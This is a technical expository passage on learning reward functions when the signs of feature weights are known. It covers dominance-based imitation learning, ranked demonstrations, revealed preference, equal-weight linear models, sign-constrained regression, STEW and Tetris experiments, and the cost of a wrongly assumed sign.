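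Their method, MinSubFI, uses negative subdominance as the reward in ordinary deep reinforcement learning. It samples behaviour from the current policy, compares it with the demonstrations on every feature, and adjusts the policy to reduce subdominance. It has no separate reward-learning step. Some versions compare short snippets, because a demonstration that is poor overall can contain a good stretch.

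The experiments use 100 demonstrations from deliberately mediocre policies in each of five simulated control tasks, plus a sixth set from people who played the lunar lander with a game controller. GAIL is the imitation method from the previous section, and T-REX learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. The first four columns of numbers give average true scores, where higher is better. The last two give how often a method's behaviour dominates a demonstration, divided by how often a randomly chosen demonstration does.

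| Task | Demonstrations | GAIL | T-REX, same features | MinSubFI | Dominance, GAIL | Dominance, MinSubFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 116 | 200 | 199 | 198 | 2.24 | 2.64 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 256 | 195 | 268 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| Hopper | 858 | 601 | 2,657 | 1,470 | 6.40 | 1.63 |
| Half-cheetah | 686 | 1,595 | 1,535 | 1,591 | 3.99 | 1.93 |
| Walker | 891 | 489 | 90 | 1,688 | 0.00 | 1.44 |
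| Lunar lander, people | 173 | −254 | −310 | 193 | – | – |

The MinSubFI figures are for the version that compares whole trajectories and samples new behaviour as it learns. It was the only method to beat the average demonstration on all six tasks. With the human players, though, the margin was small (193 against 173, over three training runs), and the four other versions scored between −487 and 6. Its dominance rates are consistent but modest, and on the lunar lander it dominated demonstrations hardly more often than a random demonstration did.

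High dominance rates don't always go with high scores either. On the hopper, GAIL has by far the highest rate but scores below the demonstrations. On the walker, the same is true of behavioural cloning, which predicts the demonstrator's next action (a rate of 8.73 and a score of 526). This is probably because episodes can end early. The features are all penalties, so a robot that falls over at once can dominate a demonstration that kept going, much as the delivery robot could avoid every penalty by docking.

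Shah and colleagues describe this problem in their training. In their example, each step costs 10 until the agent reaches the goal. A demonstration that succeeds after four steps costs 40, a slower success costs 60, and a run that fails after three steps costs 30, so the failure dominates the demonstration. To address this, they pad short episodes with a fixed cost per step up to a chosen length. Their results don't show how much of the remaining dominance comes from episodes that end early.

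### Ranked demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which uses a different method to outperform the demonstrator. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best, and the learner fits a reward that reproduces the ranking. Reinforcement learning then maximizes this reward, which may produce a policy better than the best demonstration.

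A ranking gives information about the trade-off, which the signs do not. If the robot's owners say that a day of A is better than a day of C, then 13p must exceed 7, so p is above about 0.54. B now beats C by at least 0.69 under every remaining admissible reward, whereas the signs alone did not guarantee any improvement over C. The signs are still needed, because weights of (−0.5, −0.5) also put A ahead of C, and under them the best policy is E.

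T-REX also lacks the guarantee that dominance provides, since a reward can fit the ranking and still be wrong about behaviour unlike any of the demonstrations. In Shah and colleagues' tests, the version that used their features had the highest score of any method on the hopper, but it scored 90 on the walker, and its dominance rate was zero on every task. They explain that aggressive optimization of an estimated reward tends to perfect one or two features and neglect the others. On the pole-balancing task, T-REX kept the pole up almost perfectly but moved the cart sideways far more than the demonstrations did.

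Ranking also takes work, which Ziebart and colleagues wanted to avoid. Some later methods rank automatically, for example by assuming that a policy gets worse as random noise is added to it. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail when most of the demonstrations are very poor.

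## How much of the ambiguity known signs remove

A ranking of A above C gives the robot's learner information about the trade-off between parcels and clearance, which known signs never provide. Suppose the owners' true weights are (0.5, 0.5). The table lists some wrong weights that a learner might consider.

| Wrong weights | What they imply | What rules them out |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Every policy is equally good | Normalising the weights |
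| (−0.5, −0.5) | The best policy is the worst, and the reverse | Signs |
| (0.9, −0.1) | Keeping away from people is slightly bad | Signs |
| (0.9, 0.1) | A parcel matters nine times as much as clearance | Neither |

Normalising here means fixing the length of the weight vector. Requiring the weights to sum to one instead, without fixing their signs, also excludes (−0.5, −0.5), because it assumes that the features are good on balance. Both rules exclude the all-zero weights, but neither excludes every reward that treats all behaviour as equally good.

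An optimal demonstrator already rules out the fully reversed reward, since reversal turns the best policy into the worst. In that case, known signs only help by ruling out partial reversals, such as (0.9, −0.1). They also help rule out full reversal when the demonstrator is poor, as E is.

### More is better, in economics

Economists met the same problem when they tried to infer preferences from purchases, an approach called revealed preference that goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. The data are the prices a shopper faced on several occasions and the bundle of goods bought each time. According to Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, any such data fit a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles, so without further assumptions no purchases can contradict utility maximisation.

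The usual extra assumption is local non-satiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that the shopper prefers. Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a shopper spends 5 on one apple and two pears, although two apples and one pear would have cost only 4. Some bundle very close to the cheaper one was better than it and also affordable. The bundle the shopper bought must be at least as good as that nearby bundle, so it is strictly better than the cheaper one. If the prices swap and the shopper now spends 5 on two apples and one pear, the same reasoning gives the opposite ranking. No locally non-satiated preference can explain both purchases.

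Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if the data contain no cycles of this kind, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase. A shopper's choices therefore can't distinguish non-satiation from the stronger assumption that more of every good is better.

The stronger assumption does make a difference for the robot because, unlike a shopper, it cannot always choose less. Someone who buys two pears could have bought one and saved money, so the purchase already suggests that pears are good. Someone who buys none may dislike pears or find them too expensive, and the purchases don't show which. The robot has no policy with less of both features than E, so a demonstrator who wanted less of both would choose E. If the robot could also reach (0, 0), E would lie inside the attainable region, and only the all-zero weights would make it optimal. If it could discard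 parcels and clearance separately, watching A would reveal both signs, since A would have to be at least as good as (9, 0) and (0, 2).

Afriat's test is a set of linear inequalities, so a linear program can check it, much as LPAL's program checks whether the demonstrator is optimal for some admissible reward. Each solution gives a utility function, and there are usually many, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses the test to estimate a set of utilities instead of a single reward. Economics and inverse reinforcement learning have mostly developed separately. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the two fields as similar in spirit but notes that economists have made little use of inverse reinforcement learning. Economists want to know preferences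 so that they can predict behaviour under new conditions, such as how investors would respond to a tax on trading, which they can't do from a record of past behaviour alone.

### Counting directions

Only the direction of the weight vector affects which policy is best, so we can measure ambiguity by the share of directions that remain possible. With two features, the directions form a circle. Let θ be the angle from the parcel axis towards the clearance axis, so that w = (cos θ, sin θ).

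Policy A is optimal when it does at least as well as B and E, and it then beats C too. The two conditions are

3w₁ − 5w₂ ≥ 0 and 5w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 0

The first condition fails when θ rises above 31.0°, the direction of (5, 3), and the second fails when θ falls below −121.0°, the direction of (−3, −5). A learner that watches A and assumes it is optimal can therefore narrow θ only to a range of 152°. This range includes weights such as (−0.3, −0.7), which describe an owner who dislikes punctual parcels and dislikes clearance even more. Known signs restrict θ to between 0° and 90°, which reduces the range to 31°.

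B is optimal when 5w₂ ≥ 3w₁, so that it does at least as well as A, and 3w₁ ≥ 2w₂, so that it does at least as well as C. These conditions put θ between 31.0° and 56.3°. This 25° range already lies within the quarter where both weights are positive, so knowing the signs doesn't narrow it.

| Policy observed | Range left without signs | Range left with signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360° | 90° |
| A | 152° | 31° |
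| B | 25° | 25° |
| C | 138° | 34° |
| E | 45° | 0° |

Known signs remove the most ambiguity for demonstrators at the sides of the region, who pursue one feature and neglect the other. B does well on both features, so its behaviour already shows that both are good. For E, no weights remain once the signs are imposed, so either E isn't optimal or a sign is wrong.

The angles depend on the units, so they shouldn't be taken too literally. Halving all the clearance numbers moves the boundary between A and B from 31° to 50° without changing anything the robot does. Known signs still leave a quarter of the circle in any units.

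Each known sign halves the set of weight directions, so knowing the signs of all k weights leaves 1/2^k of them. That is about one in a thousand for ten features and about one in 17 million for the 24 features of the helicopter project.

The directions that remain after this reduction can still be far apart. Without known signs, two candidate rewards can point in opposite directions, 180° apart. With them, the rewards can be at most 90° apart, however many features there are, because the inner product of two non-negative vectors can't be negative. That is the angle between a reward that depends only on parcels and one that depends only on clearance. When there are many features, two admissible directions picked at random are typically about 50° apart, compared with about 90° for two unrestricted ones.

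### Which comparisons the signs settle

A learner usually needs to know which of two options is better, not what the weights are. The signs of the weights are enough to determine this when one option dominates the other. Decision researchers call this simple dominance, to distinguish it from a weaker relation that also uses the order of the weights.

Known signs settle a comparison between two options only if the feature differences are all non-negative or all non-positive. This condition, simple dominance, becomes rarer as features are added. If every direction of difference is equally likely, it holds with probability 2/2^k for k features. With ten features, the signs exclude 99.9% of weight directions but settle 0.2% of comparisons.

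The situation improves if the designer can also put the weights in order of size. Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice*, give the example of a hiring committee whose members disagree about the exact weights of the candidates' attributes but agree on which attributes matter more. Let Δᵢ be the difference between two options on feature i, with the features listed from the largest weight to the smallest. For three features,

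w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ = (w₁ − w₂)Δ₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(Δ₁ + Δ₂) + w₃(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃)

The multipliers on the right are all nonnegative, so the first option is at least as good whenever it satisfies cumulative dominance, meaning that the running totals Δ₁, Δ₁ + Δ₂ and Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ are also nonnegative.

Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, illustrates it with two piles of American coins. One has six dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins, and the other has three, five and one. The first pile doesn't simply dominate, since it has fewer fifty-cent coins. But its running totals are 6, 10 and 12 against 3, 8 and 9, so anyone who knows which coins are worth more can tell that it is worth more, without knowing the value of any coin. (It is worth $8.20, and the other $5.60.)

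For the robot, the known signs determine one of the six comparisons among A, B, C and E, ranking B above E. If the owners add that clearance matters at least as much as parcels, B also ranks above A, and C ranks above both A and E. The comparisons of B with C and A with E remain undetermined.

The formula shows that knowing the order of the weights means knowing the signs of the gaps between them. A designer can therefore replace the features with their running totals, or with running averages to keep the scale, and use MWAL or LPAL unchanged. With A as the demonstrator, the guaranteed gain was zero under signs alone. Knowing the order as well raises it to 1, which the learner gets by following B. Unlike the signs, however, the order depends on the units. Recording parcels in half-deliveries halves the weight on each recorded unit, which can change which weight is larger.

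Baucells and colleagues calculated how often each kind of dominance should occur when attributes are binary and independent. With two options and even odds on every attribute, a given option is at least as good as the other on any one attribute with probability 3/4. The probability of simple dominance by either option across k attributes, counting identical options as dominance, is therefore 2(3/4)^k − (1/2)^k. The probability of cumulative dominance takes a longer calculation under the same assumptions.

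| Attributes | Settled by signs | Settled by signs and order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72% | 97% |
| 10 | 11% | 67% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 49% |

The formula Baucells and colleagues derived for simple dominance also covers larger choices. With five options and ten attributes, the chance that one option is at least as good as all the others on every attribute is 0.9%.

### Fifty-one datasets

Real-world attributes aren't independent. Şimşek measured both kinds of dominance on 51 datasets from fields including medicine, sport and ecology, with between 3 and 21 attributes each. The task was to say which of two objects scores higher on some outcome, such as the return on a house. For each dataset, Şimşek fitted a linear rule to objects outside the pair being compared, then checked whether that rule's signs, or its signs and order, were enough to determine its choice. In a second version, Şimşek split every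 numeric attribute at its median to make it a yes-or-no attribute.

| | Numeric attributes | Yes-or-no attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs settled by signs, average | 25% | 51% |
| Lowest and highest dataset | 0% and 91% | 7% and 100% |
| Pairs settled by signs and order, average | 58% | 87% |
| Lowest and highest dataset | 11% and 94% | 61% and 100% |

The averages don't show how skewed the distribution across datasets is. In the median dataset with numeric attributes, signs settled only 16% of pairs. Signs settle more pairs when attributes are yes-or-no, largely because these attributes produce more ties, and an attribute on which two objects tie can't prevent one from dominating the other.

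Şimşek also scored a decision-maker who picks the dominant object when there is one and otherwise guesses. With numeric attributes, this decision-maker reached 77% of the linear rule's accuracy using signs, and 91% using signs and order. The linear rule was right about 79% of the time, so guessing on every pair would already reach roughly 63% of its accuracy. Knowing the signs adds only about 14 percentage points to that, and knowing the order adds about 14 more.

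The study's setup favors both kinds of knowledge, because the signs and the order come from the fitted rule and so can't disagree with it. The regression could also set some weights to zero, which removes those attributes from the comparison. A person guessing the signs has neither advantage, and Şimşek notes that the results show that simple rules can succeed, not that any particular one does.

A cruder way to use the order of the weights is to choose between two objects by the most heavily weighted attribute on which they differ, ignoring all later attributes. This rule agreed with the full linear rule on 83% of pairs with numeric attributes and 93% of pairs with yes-or-no attributes. Agreement is guaranteed only in special cases, such as yes-or-no attributes with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, where no combination of later attributes can outweigh an earlier one.

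### Tetris

Tetris gives a larger choice at each step. The player drops a piece onto a grid, and a row disappears when it is full. Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal (2016), in *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris*, found that in most positions a player can choose well without knowing an evaluation function that scores well in the game. According to *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019), the median number of legal placements for a piece is 17. Removing those that another placement simply dominates leaves a median of 3, and removing those that another cumulatively dominates leaves a median of 1. In at least half of positions, then, the signs and order of the weights are enough to identify the move.

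The signs and the order come from BCTS, a strong Tetris program that scores each placement by a weighted sum of eight features and plays the one with the highest score. Most of the features measure faults, such as holes under the surface or the height at which the piece lands. According to the ICML reviews of *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris*, the positions came from good play, by BCTS or by people. Because the signs and the order are those of BCTS, the surviving placements include its choice or one it scores equally, but no independent standard shows that this choice is the best move.

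One reviewer worried that the lesson was only that good feature design makes decisions easy. Another asked whether any linear function would show the same pattern, whatever its weights and features. For simple dominance, it would not. If 17 options had eight independent features with no ties, about 16 would remain undominated on average, compared with 3 in Tetris. Tetris differs because placements often tie on a count, and because a bad placement tends to be bad on several features at once. For example, covering an empty square can add a hole, deepen the pile above it and add a row with holes in it, which are three of the eight features. The first reviewer is therefore partly right, but this supports using known signs, because trade-offs seldom matter when features get worse together.

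Hand-written rules for Tetris suggest something similar. Until 2008 the best program was one that Pierre Dellacherie, by his own account an average player, tuned by trial and error. Five of its six features had weights of 1 or −1, and the sixth, the number of holes, had a weight of −4. It cleared 660,000 lines on average, while BCTS, whose weights came from an automated search, cleared 35 million.

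The Tetris weights belong to an evaluation function, not to the reward, which is one point per cleared line. The evaluation function partly reflects what a placement will lead to later, so it makes sense to discard a single dominated move. With reward features, a move that is worse on every feature now may lead to something better, so a learner given only the signs of the reward weights has to compare whole policies by their feature expectations.

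### Policies worth keeping

Multi-objective reinforcement learning compares whole policies when an agent has several rewards and may not know how its user will trade them off. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the feature expectations of all such policies form the Pareto front. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) relates the set of policies worth keeping to what the designer knows about the user. The designer must keep the whole front if the user's satisfaction is only known to rise with each feature, but the policies on the convex hull are enough if satisfaction is a weighted sum with positive weights.

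For the robot, the front consists of the edges from A to B and from B to C, which contain infinitely many mixtures. But one of A, B and C is optimal under any admissible reward, so a designer who trusts the linear form can keep only those three. A user whose satisfaction equals the smaller of the two feature expectations would want the mixture at (6.375, 6.375), which is on the front but is not one of the three. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) likewise finds that the solution sets become significantly larger when the user's utility is increasing but not linear.

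*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out that a dominated policy always loses under a strictly increasing utility, such as one with all weights positive, but can tie for best under one that ignores a feature. The demonstrator at (9, 1) ties with A when only parcels count. Discarding the demonstrator loses no reward, because A is never worse.

How much the signs narrow the choice depends mostly on how many features there are and how much they conflict. Among 1,000 options with independent features, on average about 7 are undominated with two features, 29 with three and 765 with ten. When every state–action pair is its own feature, no policy is dominated. Allowing policies that choose actions at random makes the Pareto front infinite in most problems. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013) shows that the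 front can be very large even with two objectives and deterministic policies. Assuming that users prefer balanced outcomes removes some of the front, but the paper finds that what remains can still be very large.

The designer can settle for an approximation, keeping a small set of policies such that, for every undominated policy, some member of the set comes within a factor of 1 + ε of it on every feature. If every feature total lies between 1 and K, a set of at most

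⌈log K / log(1 + ε)⌉^k

policies is enough, because one can divide the space into a grid and keep one policy per cell. With totals up to 10 and ε = 0.1, that is at most 625 policies for two features. For ten features the limit is about 95 trillion, although many cells would be empty in practice. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) avoids storing separate policies by using one neural network that takes the preference as an input. Someone still has to supply that preference when the agent acts.

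## What known signs add to a small amount of data

Known signs never determine the trade-off between features, so a learner that needs one must get it from data, such as demonstrations, choices between options or measured outcomes. But the signs reduce the amount of data it needs. Much of the early evidence comes from psychologists who predicted outcomes such as students' grades. They used the same kind of weighted sum, but to forecast a number instead of to score behaviour.

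### Equal weights

Psychologists had found that a linear formula fitted to an expert's judgements usually predicts better than the expert does. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) asked whether the expert's weights mattered at all. Dawes standardised the variables to the same spread and coded each one so that a higher value predicted a higher outcome. A computer then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each problem. The table gives the correlations between prediction and outcome that Dawes reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

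| Outcome | Data | Human judges | Random weights, correct signs | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 scores | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 students, 10 variables | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 111 students, 3 variables | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

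Equal weights beat the average set of random weights in all three rows. They also beat the fitted weights in every row except the largest dataset, which has 78 patients per score. According to Dawes, fitted weights start to do better at 15 to 20 observations per variable, although equal weights still won on the teachers' ratings, which had about that many.

The method also works without any outcome to fit, which is closer to designing a reward. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, but officials couldn't agree on how to weigh stopping power, injury to the person shot and danger to bystanders. Two researchers had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each and added the ratings with equal weights. The winning bullet stopped people better than the one in use and injured them less, so it was better whatever the trade-off, and the city adopted it. Choosing it over other undominated bullets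 did depend on the weights. The two kinds of harm were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights on the three features gave harm about two-thirds of the total weight. Listing a feature twice under different names has a similar effect.

### Bias and variance

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated how much less of the outcome's variance equal weights explain than the true weights. For k uncorrelated, standardised features with true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, weighting every feature 0.5 explains k/48 less of the variance on average. (Wainer printed k/96, an arithmetic slip.) Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, pointed out that this result can apply to at most three features, because four or more with such weights would explain over 100% of the variance.

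Rozeboom's own formula has no such limit. Let v be the standard deviation of the true weights divided by their mean. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal spread, the squared correlation between the equally weighted total and the correctly weighted one is

1 / (1 + v²)

For weights spread evenly between zero and some maximum, v² is 1/3, where v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If the features are uncorrelated, equal weights then keep 75% of the variance that the true weights would explain. With ten features and an average correlation of 0.3 between them, equal weights keep about 94%. If the weights can have either sign, their mean can be close to zero, v has no upper limit, and the equally weighted total may have almost nothing to do with the true one. Recoding the features by their known signs moves the mean away from zero. Equal weights can still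 do poorly when the signs are correct. If only one of ten uncorrelated features matters, they keep just 10% of the variance.

Equal weights therefore have a systematic error, called bias, that more data does not remove. Fitted weights are correct on average, but in a small sample chance pushes each one too high or too low, an error called variance. Suppose ten uncorrelated features have true weights spread evenly between 0 and 0.3 and together explain 30% of the variation in the outcome. Equal weights lose about 7 of those 30 percentage points. Ordinary regression on n observations loses about 700/(n − 11) points, so it needs about 105 observations to match equal weights. If nobody knew the signs and half the features were coded backwards, regression would overtake equal weights after about 36 observations.

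### When the constraint is enough by itself

A learner can also fit the sizes of the weights to the data while holding their signs fixed. Non-negative least squares does this by minimising the squared prediction error without letting any weight go below zero. It sets no upper limit on the weights.

Sign constraints can strongly limit overfitting. With many features and few observations, regression can fit the noise by giving large positive weights to some features and large negative weights to others, so that their contributions nearly cancel and what remains follows the noise. If all the weights must be non-negative and the features tend to rise together, the contributions can't cancel this way. Large weights then produce large predictions, which fit the data badly, so the total weight stays small.

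Slawski and Hein (2012), in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, make this precise with the quantity

τ² = the minimum over w of wᵀΣw, where w ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₖ = 1

Here Σ is the matrix of average products between pairs of features, with each feature scaled so that its average square is 1. The minimum is taken over the admissible weights, so τ² is the smallest average squared score that any admissible reward gives the observed options. When τ² stays above a fixed positive number, the constraint acts like an added penalty on the sum of the weights. Non-negative least squares therefore has no penalty strength to tune, unlike the Lasso, the method statisticians normally use to add such a penalty.

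If every pair of features has a correlation of ρ, then τ² = 1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ. With ρ = 0.3, τ² stays above 0.3 however many features there are. With uncorrelated features, it is 1/k, which shrinks towards zero as features are added, and the protection disappears. Slawski and Hein show that, for uncorrelated features and an outcome that is pure noise, each fitted weight is the ordinary regression weight, or zero if that is negative. Half the weights are then zero, and the constraint removes only about half of the overfitting.

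*Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression* (Meinshausen, 2012) uses the same condition and bounds the total error in the weights. The bound is proportional to s√(log k / n), where s is the number of features that matter, k is the total number of features, and n is the number of observations, so adding irrelevant features raises it only slightly. Meinshausen tested the method on 1,000 simulated networks of 25 to 400 nodes, in which some internal nodes leaked and the learner saw only the losses at the outer ends. A node can't have a negative leak, and a leak raises the loss at every end it feeds, so the condition holds. Adding a limit on the total weight generally made the method worse at finding the leaks.

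A designer can compute τ² before collecting any outcomes, because it depends only on the features. In reward learning, these are usually differences between two options. The condition on τ² then holds when options that are better on one feature tend to be better on the others, but in that case the trade-off between features seldom matters. If a gain in parcels always comes with an equal loss of clearance for the robot, equal weights on the two cancel completely, so τ² is zero and the constraint alone gives no protection against overfitting. Listing both a feature and its negative also makes τ² zero, and the same doubling of the feature list removed Syed and Schapire's guaranteed gain.

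### How many comparisons a signed weight vector can fit

Learning reward weights from choices between pairs of options means finding weights w for which w·Δ is positive for each choice, where Δ is the chosen option's features minus the other's. This is the same problem as training a perceptron, a classifier that outputs yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum. A perceptron with k weights can typically reproduce up to 2k random answers, a number called its storage capacity. In 1989, Daniel Amit, Michael Wong and Colin Campbell showed that fixing the signs of the weights halves this capacity to k.

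Knowing that clearance is good is equivalent to knowing the answer to one comparison between two options that differ only in clearance. With m observed choices and k known signs, the learner's weights must therefore fit m + k answers. Suppose the feature differences are random and as likely to be positive as negative on each feature. By J. G. Wendel's 1962 theorem, the probability that some weights on d features fit N random answers equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

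| Random answers | Some weights fit them all | Some non-negative weights fit them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 15 | 91% | 15% |
| 20 | 50% | 3% |

If someone answers 15 questions about ten features and the learner finds weights with the known signs that fit every answer, that is good evidence that the weights describe something real. It would be weak evidence if the signs were free, because some weights would probably fit even if the person had answered at random. If no weights with the known signs fit, the person answered inconsistently, the reward isn't linear in these features, or a sign is wrong.

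In a search like Shi and Knox's, knowing k signs would save k questions if each answer halved the set of weights still possible, but real questions rarely split the set so evenly.

### Pulling the weights towards each other

Equal weights ignore the data on trade-offs, and non-negative least squares can trust a small sample too much. Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019), in *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*, combine the strengths of the two. Their method, STEW (Shrinkage Toward Equal Weights), recodes the features by their known signs and then minimises

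‖y − Xw‖² + λ Σ (wᵢ − wⱼ)², with the second sum over all pairs i < j

The first term is the squared error on the training data, where X holds the features and y the outcomes. The second penalises differences between weights. With λ = 0 this is ordinary regression, and as λ grows the weights converge to a single shared value, which is also fitted to the data. Cross-validation sets λ by testing each candidate value on data held back from the fit. Weights of (0.9, 0.1) have a penalty of 0.64λ, while (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) have none. STEW therefore tends towards correct signs only because the recoding makes a shared positive weight fit the data. A weight can still turn negative if this reduces the squared error by more than it increases the penalty.

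Lichtenberg and Şimşek prove that recoding the features reduces the bias of equal weights but not that of ordinary regression, the Lasso or ridge regression, which pulls weights towards zero by penalising their squares. They simulated outcomes that depended on 20 independent features plus noise, and averaged over 400 datasets for each way of drawing the true weights. The second column below follows from their theorem.

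| True weights uniform between | Predictable variance that the best equal weights capture | Results on small samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 90% | STEW best, non-negative Lasso far behind |
| −0.5 and 1.5 | 46% | STEW best, with a smaller lead |
| −1 and 1 | 5% | STEW best, non-negative Lasso clearly worse than ridge and the ordinary Lasso |

The non-negative Lasso adds a Lasso penalty to the sign constraint, and it always did better than the constraint alone. This agrees with the theory, since the constraint gives little protection when features are independent. STEW, ridge and the Lasso did equally well on large samples.

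The last row is surprising because with weights centred on zero there are no signs to know in advance. Lichtenberg and Şimşek take it as evidence that STEW is robust, and they report that STEW also beat ridge when the true weights came from a normal distribution with mean zero. In that case no method can beat correctly tuned ridge regression on average, because ridge computes the best possible estimate. Their breakdown of the errors shows that ridge had almost no variance and high bias on small samples, so cross-validation probably made its penalty too strong. The results with known signs don't depend on this.

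With 200 features, half of them irrelevant, STEW did best over much of the range of sample sizes. With 90% irrelevant, the Lasso methods overtook it, because they can set weights to exactly zero, while STEW pulls weights towards equality. VRM puts a Dirichlet prior on its weights, which can have either effect within the admissible set. If the prior's parameters are all equal, values above 1 pull the weights together and values below 1 favour a few large weights.

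### Thirteen real datasets

Lichtenberg and Şimşek then predicted outcomes in 13 real datasets and varied where the signs came from. To predict the rents of 2,053 apartments, they guessed the signs themselves, for example that warm water and newer construction raise the rent. Equal weights and STEW beat the non-negative Lasso and the elastic net (a mix of ridge and the Lasso) at every sample size, and equal weights did best.

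The researchers couldn't guess most of the signs for a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, so they simulated a physician's knowledge by fitting a Lasso to the whole dataset, dropping the features it set to zero and taking the signs of the rest. Equal weights did best with up to 25 patients in the training set and fell behind after 40. Over all 13 datasets, with signs obtained this way, STEW beat both rivals on five and matched them on eight. These signs came partly from the data used for testing, so they are probably better than a real expert's would be.

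When Lichtenberg and Şimşek estimated the signs from the training set alone, using each feature's correlation with the outcome, STEW lost its average advantage and performed about as well as the elastic net. Its advantage in the other tests therefore came from the known signs, which added information missing from the small samples.

### Tetris from three samples

The Tetris experiment is closer to learning from demonstrations. The learner scores each placement of a piece by a weighted sum of the eight BCTS features. In each position, it simulates every available placement seven times, ten moves ahead, and plays the one that clears the most lines on average. It records this choice, together with the features of all the alternatives, as one training sample. Then it refits the weights to make the recorded choices likely under a model where a placement's probability is proportional to the exponential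 of its score.

With the STEW penalty and signs copied from BCTS, the learner averaged more than 1,000 cleared lines per game on a 10 by 10 board after three samples. Versions with a ridge penalty, non-negative weights or no regularisation needed considerably more samples to play as well. Each sample is a choice among up to 34 placements, which gives up to 33 comparisons. After 100 samples and at most 238,000 simulated moves, the average reached 4,800 lines. The best earlier results used 8 million simulated moves in each round of learning.

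This comparison understates how much the signs help, because every version, including the one with no regularisation, used them to discard dominated placements before choosing.

### Learning the signs first

Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019), in *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning*, withheld the signs of the feature weights. Learning became much slower, even with the STEW penalty. They write that the size of this effect surprised them because signs are usually easy to estimate. Their new algorithm first estimates the signs, then the sizes.

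1. Start with every feature's sign undecided.
2. In each position, choose a placement by simulation, using a policy that adds up the features with decided signs, all weighted equally, and ignores the rest.
3. For each feature, check whether the chosen placement scores higher than most of the alternatives or lower, and count one vote for a positive or a negative sign.
4. Fix a feature's sign once a binomial test finds the votes too lopsided to be chance.
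5. When every sign is fixed, switch to the earlier method with a strong STEW penalty, and weaken it with each new sample.

At a significance threshold of 5%, six votes in a row for the same sign are enough to accept it. In the illustrated run, the algorithm had all eight signs after about 36 positions. Across 100 repetitions, it learned faster than every other version that wasn't given the signs, and it soon played almost as well as the version that was. The others were still far behind after 400 positions.

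The test has two weaknesses outside Tetris. It runs again after every vote and stops only when all the features have signs, so even a feature that doesn't matter will eventually get one by chance. It also tests each feature separately. Suppose the robot's owners have true weights of (0.9, 0.1) and choose among A, B, C and E. They pick A, which has the most parcels and the least clearance, so the choice counts as a vote that clearance is bad. Six such choices would give clearance the wrong sign. This seldom happens in Tetris, where faults tend to occur together, but where features conflict, a designer who already knows that clearance is good can supply a sign that the test gets wrong.

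## What happens when an assumed sign is wrong

MWAL and LPAL take the signs from their designers and never check them against the demonstrations. Both try to raise every feature, so if a sign is wrong, the learner tries to produce more of something its owners want less of.

### The size of the loss

Suppose people in the building have to take their parcels from the robot by hand, so they want it to come close. The true weights are (0.3, −0.7), but the designer has assumed that clearance is good. Let Δᵢ be the learner's gain over the demonstrator on feature i. The change in true value is

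V(learner) − V(demonstrator) = Σ wᵢ Δᵢ

and this holds whatever the signs of the weights. Policy B gains 2 over E on each feature, so it changes the value by 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.8. The guaranteed gain was 2.

The whole difference comes from the mis-signed feature. Had the designer been right, the weights would have been (0.3, 0.7), which are admissible, and the learner would have gained at least v*. Reversing one weight wⱼ takes 2|wⱼ|Δⱼ away from that gain. If only feature j has the wrong sign and the sizes of the weights sum to one, then

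true change ≥ v* − 2|wⱼ|Δⱼ

For B, the right-hand side is 2 − 2 × 0.7 × 2 = −0.8, which matches the direct calculation.

A wrong sign does more damage when the feature's weight is larger or the learner raises the feature further, so a learner can have a sign wrong and still beat the demonstrator. If it raises ten features, each with weight 0.1, by 1 and one sign is wrong, it still gains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But v* is only the smallest of the gains, and neither algorithm limits the others. If the learner raised the mis-signed feature by 10 and the rest by 1, it would do 0.1 worse than the demonstrator.

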